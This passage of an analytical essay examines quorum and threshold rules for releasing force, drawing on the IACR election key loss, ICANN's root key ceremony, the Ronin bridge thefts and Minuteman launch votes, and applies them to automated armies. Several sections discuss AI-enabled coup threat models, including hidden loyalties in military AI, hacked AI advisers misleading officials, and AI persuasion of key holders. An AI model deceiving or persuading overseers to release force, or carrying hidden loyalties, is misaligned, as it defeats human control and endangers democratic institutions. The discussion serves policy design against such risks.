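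But the Assembly has no army, and each state decides whether to follow a recommendation. After Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt with Egypt's consent. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw but did not recommend force. The override has therefore been modest, mostly because the states that would have to act kept their right to refuse.

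### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) suffered a blocking failure in its 2025 election of three directors and four officers. Its online voting system, Helios, encrypted the votes so that nobody could read the result without the keys of all three trustees. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. The association admitted that it was "technically impossible" to learn the outcome (quoted in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

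The association had chosen 3-of-3 so that no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes or determine the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. After the failure, the association voided the election and reran it with a 2-of-3 quorum. It also replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee, and promised clearer written procedures for looking after keys (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

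The new rule lets any two trustees conspire, which the old rule was meant to prevent. Heise online calls this a slight weakening. The association could have avoided most of the weakening by appointing more trustees. The table uses the same probabilities as the five-holder example.

| Quorum | Blocking risk | Capture risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-4 | 5.2% | 0.05% |
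| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |

A 3-of-5 quorum tolerates two lost keys, rather than the one that 2-of-3 tolerates, and still requires three conspirators instead of two. A reader proposed it in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The IACR has thousands of members, so it could presumably have found two more trustees.

The original rule had a practical reason behind it. In *REACTIVE*, a study of election trustees, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain that requiring every key makes the system very simple. Each trustee generates a key alone, using about a dozen lines of code that an expert can check on the spot. A general k-of-n scheme requires the trustees to exchange secret messages over several rounds, and its code is much harder to review. But the simple scheme is even more fragile than a single key, because losing any one key prevents the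 count.

Backup copies of keys reduce that danger but give thieves more to steal. In one solution in *REACTIVE*, three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of his key to the person on his left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees together hold all three. The copies lower the threshold from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 without any new mathematics or any announcement of the change.

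Benaloh and his co-authors also doubt that trustees give as much protection as the numbers suggest, because trustees tend to use identical software and press the buttons they are told to press. If one faulty program could leak all three keys, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 gave up less protection than the table implies.

### The internet's root key

Travel restrictions nearly caused a far more serious blocking failure in 2020. The domain name system turns website names into network addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the addresses are genuine. These signatures ultimately depend on one root key, which the non-profit ICANN manages. Every three months, a group met at one of two American sites to use the key in a "key signing ceremony".

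At least three volunteers from outside ICANN, called trusted community representatives, had to attend the key signing ceremony. RIPE's *KSK management* (2020) describes two safes in a room that two designated people had to open together. One safe held a deposit box for each representative's smart card, and the representatives took the keys to their boxes home. The other held the device that contained the root key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows that participants follow a detailed script, on which witnesses record their initials and the time of each step.

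On the day before the February 2020 ceremony, the lock on a safe failed. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) reports that drilling the safe open took about 20 hours of work. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted plans for the April ceremony, which ICANN had scheduled at the site in Culpeper, Virginia. Seven representatives served that site, so five would have had to be absent to prevent a quorum. If each had an independent 10% chance of being absent, the risk would have been about 0.02%, but closed borders and cancelled flights affected many of them at the same time. ICANN had spread its key holders around the world to make collusion harder, and that distance now made it harder to assemble a quorum.

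ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options in order of preference:

- hold the ceremony as planned
- use only the three representatives for Culpeper who lived in the United States, with nobody in reserve
- let ICANN's staff in Los Angeles carry out the ceremony
- stop signing the root altogether

Without new signatures, computers that checked them would have begun to reject answers in July, and ICANN expected widespread failures across the internet.

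ICANN chose to have its staff hold the ceremony. Four representatives voluntarily handed over their credentials, which different members of staff received separately, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. One of the representatives, Damas, had expected the staff to force open the deposit boxes, perhaps with a locksmith's help. On 23 April, seven people carried out the ceremony while the representatives watched online.

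The threshold was still three, but all the credential holders now worked for the same organisation. An instruction from their employer could have influenced all of them, which was much less likely with volunteers from different countries. ICANN acknowledged that the change might reduce trust in its management of the key. To compensate, it kept an outside auditor, published its recordings and let remote observers raise objections. But the observers could no longer stop a suspicious step by withholding their cards.

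The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again before early 2021. In effect, they approved the later quarters in advance, and ICANN kept those signatures and released them on the normal schedule.

ICANN handled this weakening more carefully than most. It wrote down the options beforehand, consulted the key holders and required higher authority for the more drastic steps. The president of its subsidiary PTI could abandon the original plan, ICANN's president could move to the staff ceremony, and only the board could stop signing. Still, the person who could decide that the outside holders were unavailable led the organisation whose staff would replace them. A government that copied this arrangement for armed force would give its leader a reason to declare the other key holders unavailable.

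### Ronin's forgotten permission

The game developer Sky Mavis weakened the lock on Ronin, a cryptocurrency network built for its online game, to cope with heavy use, and then forgot to restore it. Users moved money between Ronin and another blockchain through a "bridge". A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine computers, called validators, that watched over the bridge. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose five because some validators had fallen behind the network or become stuck; the threshold was therefore meant to prevent blocking.

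Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and moving money required signatures from five. When the system became overloaded with users in November 2021, the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users that ran another validator, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. For the next three months, anyone who broke into Sky Mavis could obtain all five signatures.

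On 23 March 2022, thieves did so and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) says they first compromised one employee. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw his money.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five to eight. This made theft much harder but meant that any two validators could block a withdrawal. If each validator has a 10% chance of missing a legitimate request, the chance that the request is blocked rises from 0.09% to 23%. The company also replaced its own validators and began recruiting others, aiming for 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100.

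When the bridge reopened in June, Sky Mavis no longer required eight of the nine validators to approve every withdrawal. Ronin (2022) announced that ordinary withdrawals would need approval from 70% of the validators, and larger ones 90%. The largest also needed a human review, and a daily limit applied to the rest.

In August 2024 the Ronin bridge's lock failed again. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that a software upgrade made the bridge misread the number of votes it required. According to Halborn's *Explained* (2024), the upgrade skipped a step that set the total voting weight, which left the required number of votes at zero. The people who took the money appeared willing to return it. Nobody had decided to weaken the lock this time, but a maintenance mistake can remove a quorum completely.

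### Whether locks tend to weaken

These cases may suggest that locks usually drift towards "always". A plausible explanation is that blocking shows up in drills and daily work, where an official who can't open a lock complains the same day. The risk of capture stays invisible until capture happens, because an official who could be bribed looks just like one who could not.

This experience can be misleading. Suppose five officials drill once a month under a 4-of-5 rule, and each misses one drill in ten. They have a 64% chance of at least one failed drill in a year. They then let any one official act alone, and the failures practically stop. Suppose also that plotters make an attempt once every twenty years on average, and that each official approves 5% of illegitimate orders. An attempt now succeeds 23% of the time, but there is still an 89% chance of no capture in the next ten years, so the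 officials would probably regard the new rule as a success.

Ronin fits this explanation well. Sky Mavis could see validators falling behind and users waiting, but the unused permission caused no trouble until the theft. Secrecy can also hide danger. Blair (2014), writing about journalist Eric Schlosser's investigation of nuclear accidents, said the perceived need for usable weapons overrode safety concerns. He added that secrecy kept presidents and defence secretaries from knowing how large the dangers were.

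The cryptographers and the United Nations changed their rules after actual blocking failures, but other cases fit less well. Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to prepare for an attack that had never happened, ICANN acted before the signatures ran out, and, if Blair is right about the Minuteman codes, the military removed a lock because of a delay it only feared. People can evidently imagine a blocking failure vividly enough to act on it, which leaves unexplained why they would not do the same for capture.

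In 1960 members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe, where allied aircraft stood ready with American nuclear bombs, sometimes with a single American sentry on guard. No ally had seized a weapon, but the visitors saw how easily one could, and the committee pressed for better control. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in NATO. Today I Found Out says his order covered every American nuclear weapon, but the order's title mentions only those in NATO.

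On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein connects the new locks with the fear that a low-level misunderstanding might escalate, especially after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis may have strengthened the case for the locks, but Kennedy had ordered them four months earlier. The government accepted that the locks made the weapons harder to use in an emergency, though it had not suffered a capture failure.

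Several other locks became stronger. Ronin raised its threshold after the theft, and the Soviet Union required parliament's approval for troop movements after the 1991 coup. The reported plan to revoke pre-delegation in 1976 would have been a similar change. Blair's account implies that, from 1977, the Minuteman crews had to use real codes.

Visibility still explains part of this, because an inspection or a theft can reveal capture. But whom the decision-makers distrust also seems to matter. Truman took authority from his generals, and Kennedy locked weapons that allied troops might seize. Both men made it harder for others to use the bomb while keeping their own access. By contrast, Sky Mavis received the permission that weakened Ronin, and ICANN's staff received the absent volunteers' credentials. People may find it easier to relax a lock when they trust whoever will gain from it, particularly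 if they will gain themselves. The cryptographers are an exception, since the officials who changed their rule gained little except a working election.

These cases cannot show which direction is more common. They were chosen because they illustrate the dilemma and left good records, not sampled from all the locks that governments and companies have built. Locks that stay unchanged rarely make the news, and states keep many changes to nuclear locks secret for decades. Shared cryptocurrency wallets offer a better test, because public blockchains record when the owners of many of them change their thresholds. A researcher could draw a random sample of these changes, count how many raised the threshold and how many lowered it, and check what had happened just before each one.

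## What changes when machines carry out the order

Most of the evidence on how quorums fail comes from nuclear weapons and digital wallets. Neither closely resembles an army of machines, which a government may use every day and which can surround a building without firing a shot.

### The check after the order

Soldiers can refuse an order even after a quorum has approved it. The commander who kept troops out of Leningrad in August 1991 had no key or formal vote, but his refusal worked as a veto over part of the force.

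Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. They think mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to as well. Replacing soldiers with robots could remove this check well before a country had automated its whole army, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

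The loss is easy to put into the earlier calculations. Let r be the chance that the people who receive an illegitimate order carry it out, once the quorum has approved it. The chance that an illegitimate attempt succeeds is then

capture risk × r

Suppose r is 10%. With soldiers, the 3-of-5 quorum's capture risk of 0.12% leads to a successful misuse of force in 0.012% of attempts. With machines that obey every valid order, r is 1 and this rises to 0.12%. Automation multiplies W in the best-threshold formula by 1/r, or ten in this example. If W rises from 1 to 10, the best threshold for five holders stays at 3. If it rises from 10 to 100, the best threshold becomes 4, and the blocking risk rises from 0.86% to 8.1%. A designer who can find four more independent holders does better with 5-of-9, which cuts the capture risk by a factor of 35 compared with 3-of-5 and also makes blocking less likely.

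The value of r surely varies widely between countries, and soldiers can start coups as well as stop them. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a country where officers have often seized power, locked machines might be safer than the army they replace. Replacing soldiers with machines loses the most protection in countries whose soldiers would have refused the order.

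Additional key holders can't replace everything that soldiers do. A soldier outside the parliament can see that there is no uprising, while a key holder in an office has only the report. Soldiers can also change their minds while carrying out an order. A quorum decides once, beforehand, and can't correct a mistake unless somebody can recall the machines. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But whoever controls the switch can also immobilise the army during an invasion.

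Another option, proposed by Forethought, is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any insurrection to the human army. A usurper would then need soldiers' cooperation in the situation where he most needs to do without it. However, the ground units in the hypothetical country could still shut down the parliament by surrounding it without firing.

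A machine that judges whether an order is legal can also make mistakes, either accepting an illegal order or refusing a legal one. Forethought warns that leaders might use AI to craft justifications that other AI systems accept. Units could also cause a blocking failure by wrongly concluding that a defensive war is illegal. Thousands of units running the same software would tend to make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers each make this judgement separately.

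### Spreading control over the machines

The main rule Forethought proposes for armed forces is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It describes two ways to achieve this. The first is a quorum, in which a large group of weapons acts only after several senior people approve, possibly with a court that can veto unlawful orders. In the second, each lower-ranking officer commands a small group of machines, so a general who wants to move a large force has to go through human subordinates.

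Suppose 20 officers each command a twentieth of the ground units, a usurper needs five of the officers, and each officer independently obeys 5% of illegitimate orders. The usurper then succeeds 0.26% of the time, about twice as often as against the 3-of-5 quorum. But legitimate orders are much less likely to be blocked, because an absent officer immobilises only his own units. If each officer independently misses 10% of legitimate orders, the chance that at least half the army stays in its depots is below one in 100,000.

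But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 officers obeys an illegitimate order, and a twentieth of a robot army could do serious harm. The officers are also unlikely to be independent, since they all answer to the same generals. Dividing the machines among officers therefore seems better at keeping the force available than at protecting the country from its own generals.

Both methods cover only orders that arrive through the proper channel. Forethought describes three other routes to a coup with military AI. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into the machines, a group with superior hacking skills might take them over, or someone might secretly manufacture a private force. No value of k prevents any of these. Forethought therefore recommends that several independent AI companies supply military systems and that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. It also suggests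 requiring permission from several people before anyone can use AI models that lack safeguards. If a country had a single central AI project, legislative committees and courts would help oversee it.

Davidson and his co-authors say they are very uncertain about which of these proposed rules would work best. They also warn against excessive caution, because rules that greatly reduce productivity are harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. The same applies to a quorum with a high threshold. A head of government who wants to abolish the lock would have a very good excuse if the key holders had failed to approve a long list of legitimate orders.

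### Orders every day

How quickly that list grows depends on how often the government uses the force. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a nuclear quorum could have a high blocking risk that shows up only in drills. A government might send out automated ground units every day to patrol a border or guard a power station. With one legitimate order a day, the 3-of-5 quorum from the earlier examples would block

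0.0086 × 365 = 3.1 orders a year

| Quorum | Blocking risk | Blocked orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 8.1% | 30 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 3.1 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 1.0 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.3 |

The pressure to weaken the lock therefore seems likely to be greater for an automated force than for nuclear weapons. As at Ronin, the people who run the force would see the blocked orders but probably no captures. This inference rests on the arithmetic and on locks on other things, not on observation of any automated army.

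Daily use would also keep key holders in practice, and they would quickly notice a broken device or a lost share. If this reduced each holder's chance of missing an order from 10% to 3%, the 3-of-5 quorum would block only about one order every ten years. But officials who approve the same patrol every morning may stop reading what they sign.

The Pentagon already treats slow approvals as a danger in a related area, counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. The memo covers getting equipment to troops, and the Pentagon said it did not change the rules for operational use. A similar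 rule for key holders would probably reduce blocking, but it would also make them more reluctant to refuse an illegitimate order.

The best threshold may still block legitimate orders often. Suppose plotters make an attempt once every twenty years and legitimate orders come daily, so there are 7,300 legitimate orders for each illegitimate one. With five holders, a threshold of 3 is then best if a capture failure does between about 2,800 and 470,000 times as much harm as the average blocking failure. A ratio in that range is quite plausible, since a blocked patrol might mean losing a few hours of surveillance, while a coup might end the country's democracy. The average is misleading in one respect, because the officials who delay a patrol today might delay the defence against an invasion next year.

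### What one approval covers

The number of orders is partly the designer's choice. Key holders could approve every strike, every mission, or everything the units do for a month. Suppose the country is at war and its units carry out one mission a day, with 40 strikes in each mission.

| One approval covers | Requests in 30 days | Delay | Approval fatigue | What one captured approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
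| A strike | 1,200 | Before every strike | Severe | One strike |
| A mission | 30 | Before every mission | Moderate | A day's operations |
| 30 days | 1 | Once a month | Slight | Up to a month's operations |

A quorum is far too slow to approve each strike. In the earlier example, getting three approvals out of five took 7.8 minutes on average. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US Congress to guarantee that a human operator has at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The quorum would take more than ninety times that minimum, and even this proposal includes waivers for commanders and exempts defensive systems that have to react at once. A government that wants a human decision before each strike will have to leave it to a single operator and give the quorum a larger decision.

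Fatigue could also cancel the advantage of limiting each capture to one strike. If 40 requests a day make the holders careless enough to raise each holder's chance of approving an illegitimate order from 5% to 20%, the 3-of-5 quorum's capture risk rises from 0.12% to 5.8%.

Narrow approvals help much more against deceit than against bribery. A bribed official will approve the fifth request as readily as the first, but a deceived official gets another chance to discover the truth with each request. If the chance of discovery is 30% per request, a deception has a 17% chance of lasting through five requests.

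However long an approval lasts, it has to cover movement as well as fire. If only strikes needed approval, automated units could leave their depots and surround the parliament without anyone authorizing it.

Approving missions fits "mission command", the way many Western armies say they work. A commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and trusts his subordinates to decide how to proceed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from controlling each of a subordinate's acts. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular standard for military AI, assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement, and they would replace it with meaningful human command. But they answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles behind mission command. A human subordinate given a broad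 order can still refuse to turn it against his own parliament, so a broad approval gives up more control when the subordinate is a machine.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that people should make the most important decisions even earlier. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after hearing that a threat may involve one. They risk missing an attack if they hold fire and killing civilians if they shoot. Santoro argues that a tired operator with seconds to decide and no more information than the machine is an unreliable safeguard. He wants military leaders to set the balance between the two errors when they design the system, and operators to watch for signs that the system is failing in general.

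His argument is persuasive about honest mistakes, but it does not cover usurpers. If the settings determine whom the units treat as a threat, someone who can change the settings can redirect the whole force without asking for a new approval. A quorum that approves missions should therefore also have to approve changes to the settings.

Approval for a standing period has a different weakness. Once the units are out of their depots, a plotter who controls the headquarters staff needs no approvals. He can wait for an invasion and misuse the force that the key holders have properly released. If they renew a 30-day approval throughout a two-year war, the force stays released for two years, but if they approve missions that last eight hours a day, it is released for only a third of that time.

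Designers can reduce this danger by writing limits into the approval and having the machines enforce them. Permission to defend the eastern border for 24 hours would not let the units enter the capital. The time limit is especially useful if communications fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards jammed communications as the strongest military case for autonomy, because machines that depend on a link to their operators would stop working, but it also notes that nobody can recall autonomous machines while the link is jammed. If each unit tracks the time limit on its own clock, a misused machine will stop without receiving a message. A machine defending the border as ordered will also stop, so an enemy who jammed the network for 24 hours could disarm the border force. Longer limits therefore suit units likely to be jammed, and shorter ones suit units stationed near the parliament.

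### Persuading every key holder at once

A plotter who wanted to deceive five officials used to have to spend time with each of them or find skilled helpers. An AI system can hold all five conversations at once.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI persuaders with human ones in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had eight hours of paid preparation on average and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, compared with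 a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

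The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the claims was false.

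The AI could also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters for an election campaign, but it offers little protection against a plotter, who needs the official to stay persuaded only until he signs.

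A key holder's situation differs from the experiments in more important ways. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about policies, and changing a rating had no consequences for them. An official who releases an army knows that he may go to prison if the order is illegitimate, and he can call a colleague. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. But an official in an emergency may have no time to check, and plotters could tailor their arguments to five people they have studied for months. The results make it credible that AI could influence all the holders together, but they give no estimate of c.

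If AI persuasion doubled each holder's chance of approving an illegitimate order from 5% to 10%, the 3-of-5 quorum's capture risk would rise about sevenfold, from 0.12% to 0.86%. A hostile state could also use AI persuasion to cause a blocking failure, by convincing three holders that reports of its invasion were false.

The experiments also suggest requiring every request to fit a short standard form, so that a persuader could not overwhelm the key holders with claims. The key holders would still be vulnerable to persuasion, since even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion.

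Officials may also consult an AI system, for example to summarise the intelligence. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military relies on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells everyone that a coup already has broad support. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people who supervise machines at speed tend to trust them too much and approve whatever they suggest. Its paper argues for a law and concerns operators watching weapons in combat, whereas key holders would usually have more time but might see less of the original evidence. Hackenburg's results don't settle how officials would behave, because the AI in those experiments was arguing for a position, not advising someone who had asked for help. A government could test this by giving half the key holders in a drill a false AI summary and comparing their approvals with the other half's.

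### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version covers systems that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a person in the loop for every decision to use force. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify where people exercise that judgment. The directive therefore does not require three people to approve each use of force.

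The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise calls for systems that are controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

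A chain of command differs greatly from a quorum because, although an order may pass through many people, each has a duty to obey lawful orders from above, and one person stands at the top. Machines that follow the chain of command protect the country against a rogue officer or a malfunctioning unit. They offer much less protection against a president who misuses them, especially once they have replaced subordinates who might have refused. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI inside this chain, not with outside regulators.

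It also reports that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Such limits are another informal check, and Forethought sees them as useful protection when they are written into contracts, because a government can't change them on its own. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, see the suppliers' power as a threat, since a supplier could restrict or withdraw a model that the armed forces depend on. In effect, a company that can switch off an army's software is an unappointed key holder with a veto. Wei and Shu would let the state swap one supplier's model for another and would require designated people or institutions to approve consequential actions. A quorum could provide that approval without giving any company a veto.

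American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement in each act. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", an assurance that refers to one human.

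None of these provisions requires several independent approvals before an automated force can act. States often keep the details of weapon controls secret, so such a lock may still exist in the United States or elsewhere.

The Pentagon also wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new four-star command is due to be partly working by October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, though the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's stated mission includes building large numbers of unmanned systems and delivering "persistent combat power", so it is unclear how far its commander would direct them in battle. If the commander directed most of the country's armed drones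 and needed no one else's approval, he would hold the kind of power that Forethought's rule would deny to any one person.

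## Using more than one threshold

A designer who can't find one threshold that suits every use could set several. Key holders might start an operation under one rule and stop it under another, or release a few units with fewer approvals than the whole army would need. Ronin did something similar with money when it reopened its bridge, requiring more approvals for larger withdrawals. But every extra rule gives plotters another way to seize the force or halt it, and they can choose the easiest.

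### The easiest route

Suppose the hypothetical country appoints two more key holders, for a total of nine, and requires six approvals to release the ground units. Any six key holders can then capture the force, and any four (9 − 6 + 1) can block it.

Now suppose there are several routes, meaning sequences of steps that end with the units under someone's control or at a standstill. Plotters need only one route to work, but it has to give them enough force to seize power. Someone who wants to paralyse the army also needs only one. Therefore:

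capture coalition = the smallest group that can complete any route to enough force for a seizure of power

blocking coalition = the smallest group that can complete any route to a halt

Each size is the minimum of a list, and adding an entry to a list can never raise its minimum. So a new way to release the units can make capture easier but never harder, and a new way to stop them has the same effect on blocking. The designer has to recalculate both sizes after adding each rule.

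| Rule added to 6-of-9 | Who can capture the force | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any six | Any four |
| Any two can stop an operation | Any six, until two others object | Any two |
| The threshold falls to four after an hour without contact | Any four who can isolate the other five for an hour | Any four who refuse, or six who stay silent |
| Any three can release 100 units at a time | Any three, if they can keep asking | Any four, for larger uses |
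| Any three can release all the units for two hours | Any three, if a seizure takes less than two hours | Any four, once the two hours are over |

Two rules that each look safe can also fail the test when combined. Three holders who may release only 100 units could send them to arrest the other six. If the country also has the falling threshold, the three would then need only one more approval an hour later to release the whole army.

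### Starting and stopping

A rule for stopping an operation seems attractive because a quorum may discover its mistake only after the units have left their depots. If any s holders can stop an operation, the number needed to block it is the smaller of n − k + 1 and s, so letting any two holders stop it reduces that number from four to two.

The any-two rule does make a lasting seizure harder. Plotters who want to keep the units moving must leave fewer than two holders free to object, so they need eight of the nine. Eight plus two is ten, or n + 1, which is also the combined size of the smallest coalitions that can act and block under any single threshold. For an operation that takes time, a rule that lets six holders start it and any two stop it is close to an 8-of-9 quorum.

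The two rules differ in how they count silence. A dead or unreachable holder counts against an approval but can't vote to stop an operation. If each holder misses 10% of legitimate orders, as in the earlier examples, an 8-of-9 quorum blocks 23% of them and a 6-of-9 quorum only 0.83%. If each holder would also wrongly vote to stop 1% of legitimate operations, the any-two rule halts another 0.3%. At 5%, it halts 7.1%. A low stopping threshold therefore does little harm if holders are often absent but rarely mistaken, but it does great harm if an enemy can bribe two of them to halt legitimate operations.

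If s is four, blocking still takes four holders. This doesn't help against bribery, because plotters who have bribed six holders leave only three to object. A stopping threshold of three would let those three end the seizure, but would also let any three end a legitimate defence. No value of s achieves both aims, because stopping a bribed quorum of exactly k people requires s to be at most n − k, while keeping blocking as hard as before requires s to be at least n − k + 1.

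A stopping threshold of four works much better against deceit. If six holders approve because of a forged report and three refuse, only one of the six has to discover the forgery and join the three who refused for the operation to end. The units must also be able to receive the order to stop, and a plotter with a jammer can block it.

### The Minuteman votes

American Minuteman missiles use separate rules for launching and for preventing a launch. Each underground launch centre has main responsibility for ten missiles but monitors all 50 in its squadron, which implies five centres (Cannon, 2018, *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*). To send a "launch vote", the centre's commander and deputy must turn their switches at the same moment. At the Delta One centre the switches were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*,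 so one person could not turn both at once.

Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button* that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, after the crews have used codes to enable the missiles. This is a 2-of-5 quorum of centres, and each centre's two-person crew is itself a 2-of-2 quorum. Four people can provide the votes, but only if they form two complete crews.

An inhibit switch is next to the launch switch. Cannon says that crews normally left the plastic cover over both switches open, because safety rules required instant access to the inhibit switch. But a disloyal or mistaken crew could use it to block a proper order, and Wiese reports that several centres together can override one that tries this. The second vote and the inhibit switch guard against a rogue crew launching, while the rules that let any two centres launch and several overrule one objector make an authorised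 launch harder to block.

Some descriptions of the rule add that a single vote starts a delay, after which the missiles launch unless another centre cancels. This is unconfirmed. Neither Cannon nor Wiese mentions a delay, and an officer whom Wiese quotes says that "One crew can't launch by themselves". An inhibit switch within instant reach would suit such a delay but would also be useful without one.

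If the delay exists, it is presumably meant to let a lone surviving centre retaliate. If an attack destroyed each of the five centres with an independent probability of 50%, at least two would survive 81% of the time and at least one 97% of the time. The other centres' right to cancel protects against a rogue crew, as long as those centres are intact and in contact. By the easiest-route test, the capture coalition would be one crew that could silence the other four centres until the delay ran out.

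The missiles also respond more cautiously to silence. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that crews must answer a prompt every six hours, and any launch centre can answer it. If none does so within ten minutes, the missiles begin to look for commands from an airborne command post. They still need a valid launch code, so silence alone can't launch them. Wiese reports that the aircraft can launch the missiles even if every underground crew is compromised, so protection against capture is no stronger than the checks on the aircraft and the codes.

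### Thresholds that change with time

A threshold that falls from six to four after an hour without contact is meant for a war that has killed several key holders. With the earlier probabilities, it cuts the blocking risk from 0.83% to 0.006%. If plotters could always isolate the holders who refused, it would raise the capture risk from 0.0001% to 0.064%. By these figures alone, the rule is worth having if W, the weight of capture relative to blocking, is below about 13.

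The figures assume that the holders are independent. If one party appoints four of the nine, its leader already has his coalition and only needs to cut off the other five. In 1991 the KGB cut Gorbachev's telephone lines in an afternoon. Under a falling threshold, doing so would also have removed the need for his approval.

A threshold that falls over time can also cause problems when nobody is plotting. Suppose a damaged network splits the nine holders into a group of four and a group of five. After an hour, the threshold has fallen far enough that each group can unlock the units without knowing what the other has ordered. This can't happen if the threshold never falls below five, because any two groups of five out of nine share a member.

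Deputies deal with absence better than lowering the threshold from six approvals to four. Suppose an attack kills or cuts off each person with an independent probability of 50%. At least six of the nine holders remain 25% of the time, and at least four remain 75% of the time. If each holder has a deputy in another place who takes over the key when the holder is silent, at least six keys remain usable 83% of the time, and six approvals are still required.

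Plotters may still isolate a holder to get a more pliable deputy. If they can do this to every holder who refuses, and each deputy approves 5% of illegitimate orders, the capture risk is 0.006%, about a tenth of the risk with the falling threshold. That estimate depends on who picks the deputies. If the head of government names them all, he can isolate six holders and gain control of six keys. The body that chose each holder should therefore also choose his deputy.

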